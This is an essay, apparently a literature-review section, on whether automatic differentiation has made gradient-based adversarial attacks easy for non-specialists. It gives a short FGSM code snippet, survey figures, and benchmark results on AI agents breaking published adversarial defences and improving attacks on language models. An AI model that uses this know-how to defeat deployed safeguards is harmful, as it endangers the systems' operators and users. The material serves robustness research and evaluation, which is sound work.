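Real attackers may avoid gradients because simpler methods work, or because most of them can't compute one. The second explanation conflicts with a common claim, that automatic differentiation has made gradient attacks routine for people without specialist training. The claim is easiest to check for an undefended model whose weights the attacker has. In PyTorch, the fast gradient sign method then takes four lines:

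```
x.requires_grad_()
loss = cross_entropy(model(x), y)
loss.backward()
x_adv = (x + eps * x.grad.sign()).clamp(0, 1)
```

The third line runs the backward pass, which replaces the formulas that Biggio's group derived by hand in 2013. The user supplies the model, the image x, its label y and the budget eps. The user doesn't supply a norm, because the last line steps along the sign of each derivative, which suits an ℓ∞ budget. The same four lines work on any differentiable image classifier.

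### Attack libraries

Stronger attacks take more code, and a mistake in that code can go unnoticed. The CleverHans library, first released in 2016, was an early attempt to solve this with shared reference versions of the main attacks. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that researchers who each write their own attack can't compare results, because high accuracy may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was badly written.

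Foolbox followed in 2017 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* lists interfaces to nine machine-learning libraries and describes ART as intended for researchers who run large experiments and developers who build secure applications. Three of the nine libraries build ensembles of decision trees. The outputs of these ensembles change in steps and have no useful gradient, so ART cannot rely on automatic differentiation alone.

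A library saves the user from writing the search loop, but the user still has to choose a norm and a budget and load a model in a form the library accepts. The user also relies on the library's default settings, which can be badly suited to the test, as AttackBench found with ART.

Many of these libraries also become inactive. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 public tools for testing robustness as of 21 January 2026. Only five had received any change to their main code in the previous 180 days. Twenty-two had received none, and the owner of the remaining tool had archived it. CleverHans was among the inactive tools, despite having more than 6,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The median tool became inactive after about three years and five months.

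An inactive library may still work, as Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge, and a finished implementation of an old attack needs few changes. But the machine-learning frameworks these libraries depend on keep changing, and beginners are the least able to repair an attack that no longer runs.

### A study that students can repeat

Free tutorials, including introductions by AI Village and Athalye, have long covered the basic attacks. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) designed a more recent example, *Evasion Attacks*, for students to reproduce. They trained a small network on MNIST for two passes through the training data, then attacked it with a single sign step and with 20-step PGD. Readers can run the code from top to bottom in notebooks with fixed random seeds.

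| Accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of: | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 98.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 27.9% | 1.7% |
| 20-step PGD | 98.6% | 93.9% | 75.1% | 32.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% |

These results match the pattern that specialists found years earlier. They also depended little on the random start, since accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.15 varied by less than 0.2 percentage points over five starts.

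These settings illustrate a mistake a beginner could make. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its random start, but a budget of 0.30 gives a mid-grey pixel a range 0.6 wide. The limit did no visible harm on this network, because accuracy at that budget was almost zero anyway. The same settings could make the attack look weaker than it should against a more robust model.

Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding each pixel to one of 16 grey levels. At a budget of 0.15, it raised accuracy under PGD from 32.5% to 46.6%. But they computed the adversarial images on the network without the rounding. An adaptive attacker would include the rounding in the search, treating it as the identity function on the backward pass, and would probably lower accuracy further. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration and warn against relying on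 it. A student who ran the notebook without reading that warning could easily conclude that rounding works.

The study is good evidence that the materials are simple and complete, but weaker evidence about what novices can do, because it didn't measure how many students could finish the exercise without help or how long they took.

### Programs that hide the gradient

Some people use gradient-based perturbations without programming. Fawkes, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, alters portrait photographs before their owner posts them online. It searches for a faint perturbation that makes a face-recognition model represent the person as somebody else. If a company later trains a system on the altered photographs, it should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in ordinary pictures. Glaze, from the same university, applies a similar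 idea to paintings and drawings to stop image generators from learning an artist's style.

Both programs are designed to corrupt training data, so they are poisoning tools rather than evasion attacks. They still use the same kind of search, following a gradient on a surrogate model while limiting the visible change. The user selects some pictures, starts the program and waits.

Fawkes had over 840,000 downloads by May 2022. Downloads don't measure how many people used it or how well the altered photographs worked, but they do show that specialists can package a gradient search for a mass audience. The developers chose the surrogate, the loss and the limit on visible change in advance, so using Fawkes takes no more knowledge of gradients than using a photo filter.

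### What practitioners know

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though at some of them one person did both jobs. Sixteen of the organisations built their models with frameworks such as Keras, TensorFlow or PyTorch, which can compute input gradients, but only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

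Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in the big frameworks were already hardened against attack. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would harm them most, and two named adversarial examples. The sample leaned towards large organisations in security-sensitive fields and included no startups, so awareness across industry may have been even lower.

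Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). While 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, only 28.7% reported knowledge of attacks on it. The lower figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole, because the researchers recruited partly through ART's online community and some people who declined to take part felt they didn't know enough about the subject.

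Three of the 139 respondents described an evasion incident, but none was clearly a gradient attack. One incident involved job applicants who adapted their applications to a system. The other two involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and those respondents doubted the errors were caused deliberately.

A newer paper, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little evidence about who can run these attacks. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. When they asked the eight with neural-network experience how somebody might attack a neural network, five chose poisoned training data and two chose altered inputs. A second study gave 15 students two exercises, but these concerned training data, so they don't show whether the students could have run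 a gradient attack.

The attacks could be easy even if few people know about them. A developer who has never heard of PGD might still get it working in an afternoon, and none of these studies asked respondents to try. The surveys also covered people who build and defend models, whereas the claim of ease is about anyone who might attack one. The surveys do show that having the software doesn't by itself lead people to learn about the attacks. So "routine" may describe the difficulty of the basic attacks fairly well, but it doesn't describe industry practice at the time of the surveys.

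### How often an outsider has the model

The four-line attack needs the model's weights, which outsiders often lack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their AI projects. Of these, 75.5% said the model was closed to outsiders and 7.7% said it was public. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box evasion attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, said outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

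Many systems that accepted inputs from outsiders allowed only a few queries. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, about the same share allowed an unlimited number, and 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most published black-box attacks were designed for. A quarter of respondents skipped at least one question about access, so these shares are approximate.

Closed models may be less hidden than these figures suggest. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) said they had fine-tuned somebody else's model, meaning they trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate. It's unclear from the survey how many of the original models were public, or how well attacks on them would transfer to the fine-tuned versions.

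### AI agents against published defences

An attacker without expertise may now be able to delegate the work to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code on its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents break defences against adversarial examples. Some of the defence code comes from a self-study course, whose designers rewrote published defences to be short and easy to analyse. The rest consists of implementations that researchers released with their papers or that third parties wrote.

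A March 2025 preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues describes the design, which has 24 defences in the first set and 51 in the second. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a standard ℓ∞ budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its value on the unaltered images. The table combines results from the preprint and from the version presented at the ICML conference a few months later.

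| Attacker | Teaching-style defences broken | Research-code defences broken | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | both versions |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% | preprint |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | ICML version |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% | ICML version |

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, success on research code more than doubled, while success on the teaching versions barely changed. An agent's score on the teaching versions was therefore a poor guide to its performance on research code.

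The preprint also records where the agents failed. The job had four steps, which the agent had to complete in order. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 51 research-code defences.

| Step | Defences completed | Main reason for failure at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 | complicated processing written in ordinary Python |
| Make the whole model differentiable | 22 | a component with no simple differentiable version |
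| Succeed with a single sign step | 13 | a gradient that existed but pointed nowhere useful |
| Extend it to an iterative attack | 11 | masked gradients that the agent didn't recognise |

Half of the 40 failures happened before the agent had computed any gradient. Another 18 happened because the gradient was missing or useless, the problem adaptive attacks are meant to solve. Only two happened in going from one attack step to many. The boundaries between these stages involve some judgement, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the final count doesn't.

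Old software caused particular trouble for the agents in the preprint. They broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The researchers struggled with old code too, and could reproduce only 46 of the initial 211 papers with public code after a few hours' work on each. Shared code therefore makes an attack easier mainly while somebody maintains it.

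Some published defences do improve robustness, so even a perfect attacker would probably score below 100% on the benchmark's 51 defences, and the 37% should be judged against that lower maximum. On the other hand, halving a model's accuracy is a modest goal, since human reviewers often reduced it to nearly zero.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The better results came from an agent that followed the specialists' four-step plan, which cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run, depending on the model. The newest model named in the ICML results, Opus 4, dates from May 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the 37% figure probably understates what they can do at the end of 2026.

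### Agents that follow a written audit

A June 2026 trial had much higher success rates on a much easier task. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a medical prediction model, patient data and instructions for a security audit. The agents had to write code from pseudocode for four tests, including the single sign step, and combine the results into a score. Three AI models each made 18 attempts across six combinations of dataset and prediction model.

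| AI model | Audits completed with full marks | Charges for 18 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

So someone who can't program could have obtained a correct implementation of a basic attack for less than a dollar. But the agents got full marks just for producing numbers close to those of a reference solution. They didn't have to decide which attack suited the model or notice when one had failed.

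In the sign-step test, some of the prediction models were ensembles of decision trees, so the instructions told the agent to fit a logistic regression as a surrogate and use its gradient. For a logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a single number, so the agent didn't need automatic differentiation either. The models that had been trained on adversarial examples got a perfect robustness score on this test. Eniolade acknowledges that they may have been robust, or that the surrogate's gradient may have matched them so poorly that the perturbations were little better than noise. In the second case, an agent could follow the instructions perfectly and still report that the models were robust when they weren't.

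### How much automatic differentiation contributed

Biggio's group ran the first gradient attacks without automatic differentiation. Automatic differentiation mainly let attackers use the same few lines of code on almost any differentiable network, including one with millions of weights that they don't understand. Its reverse mode also keeps the amount of computation practical, whereas numerical differentiation would need millions of runs of the network for a short attack on one photograph.

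Public weights matter as much as the software, because the software can differentiate only a program that the attacker can run. In the Gmail tests, the attack succeeded far more often with the target's weights than with those of a single surrogate model, although the researchers could compute gradients automatically in both cases.

Hardware is a small obstacle to attacking ordinary image classifiers but a serious one for some defences, such as diffusion purifiers, which can take days to attack. Automatic differentiation reduces the work of computing each gradient but not the number of gradients such an attack needs.

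The effect of shared code is harder to isolate, but *Claudini* (2026) provides some evidence from an experiment with agents. The agents could improve on more than 30 published attacks on language models, mostly by recombining and tuning them, but they did far worse without the shared library of earlier methods. They had access to gradients throughout, so the library added something that automatic differentiation did not.

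None of these studies varied the four factors separately with human novices, so we can't say how much each one contributes to the improvement. The factors also reinforce one another. A beginner who downloads an undefended classifier benefits from all four, and the claim is largely correct for them. They need some Python, or an agent that writes it, but no calculus or expensive computer.

For a defended model, the software may compute the gradient correctly and still return one that is useless for the attack. Somebody then has to notice the problem, find its cause and change the loss or the backward pass. The agent results weaken the conclusion of Tramèr's group that this work cannot be automated, since an agent can write a different attack for each defence. In 2025, though, agents still failed on most of the research code, and a user without expertise would have had trouble telling whether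 the agent had failed or the model was robust.

The difficulty of attacking a hidden model depends on whether a good surrogate is public. Attacks computed on public surrogates usually fooled commercial image models but rarely fooled commercial cars. The researchers had automatic differentiation in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.
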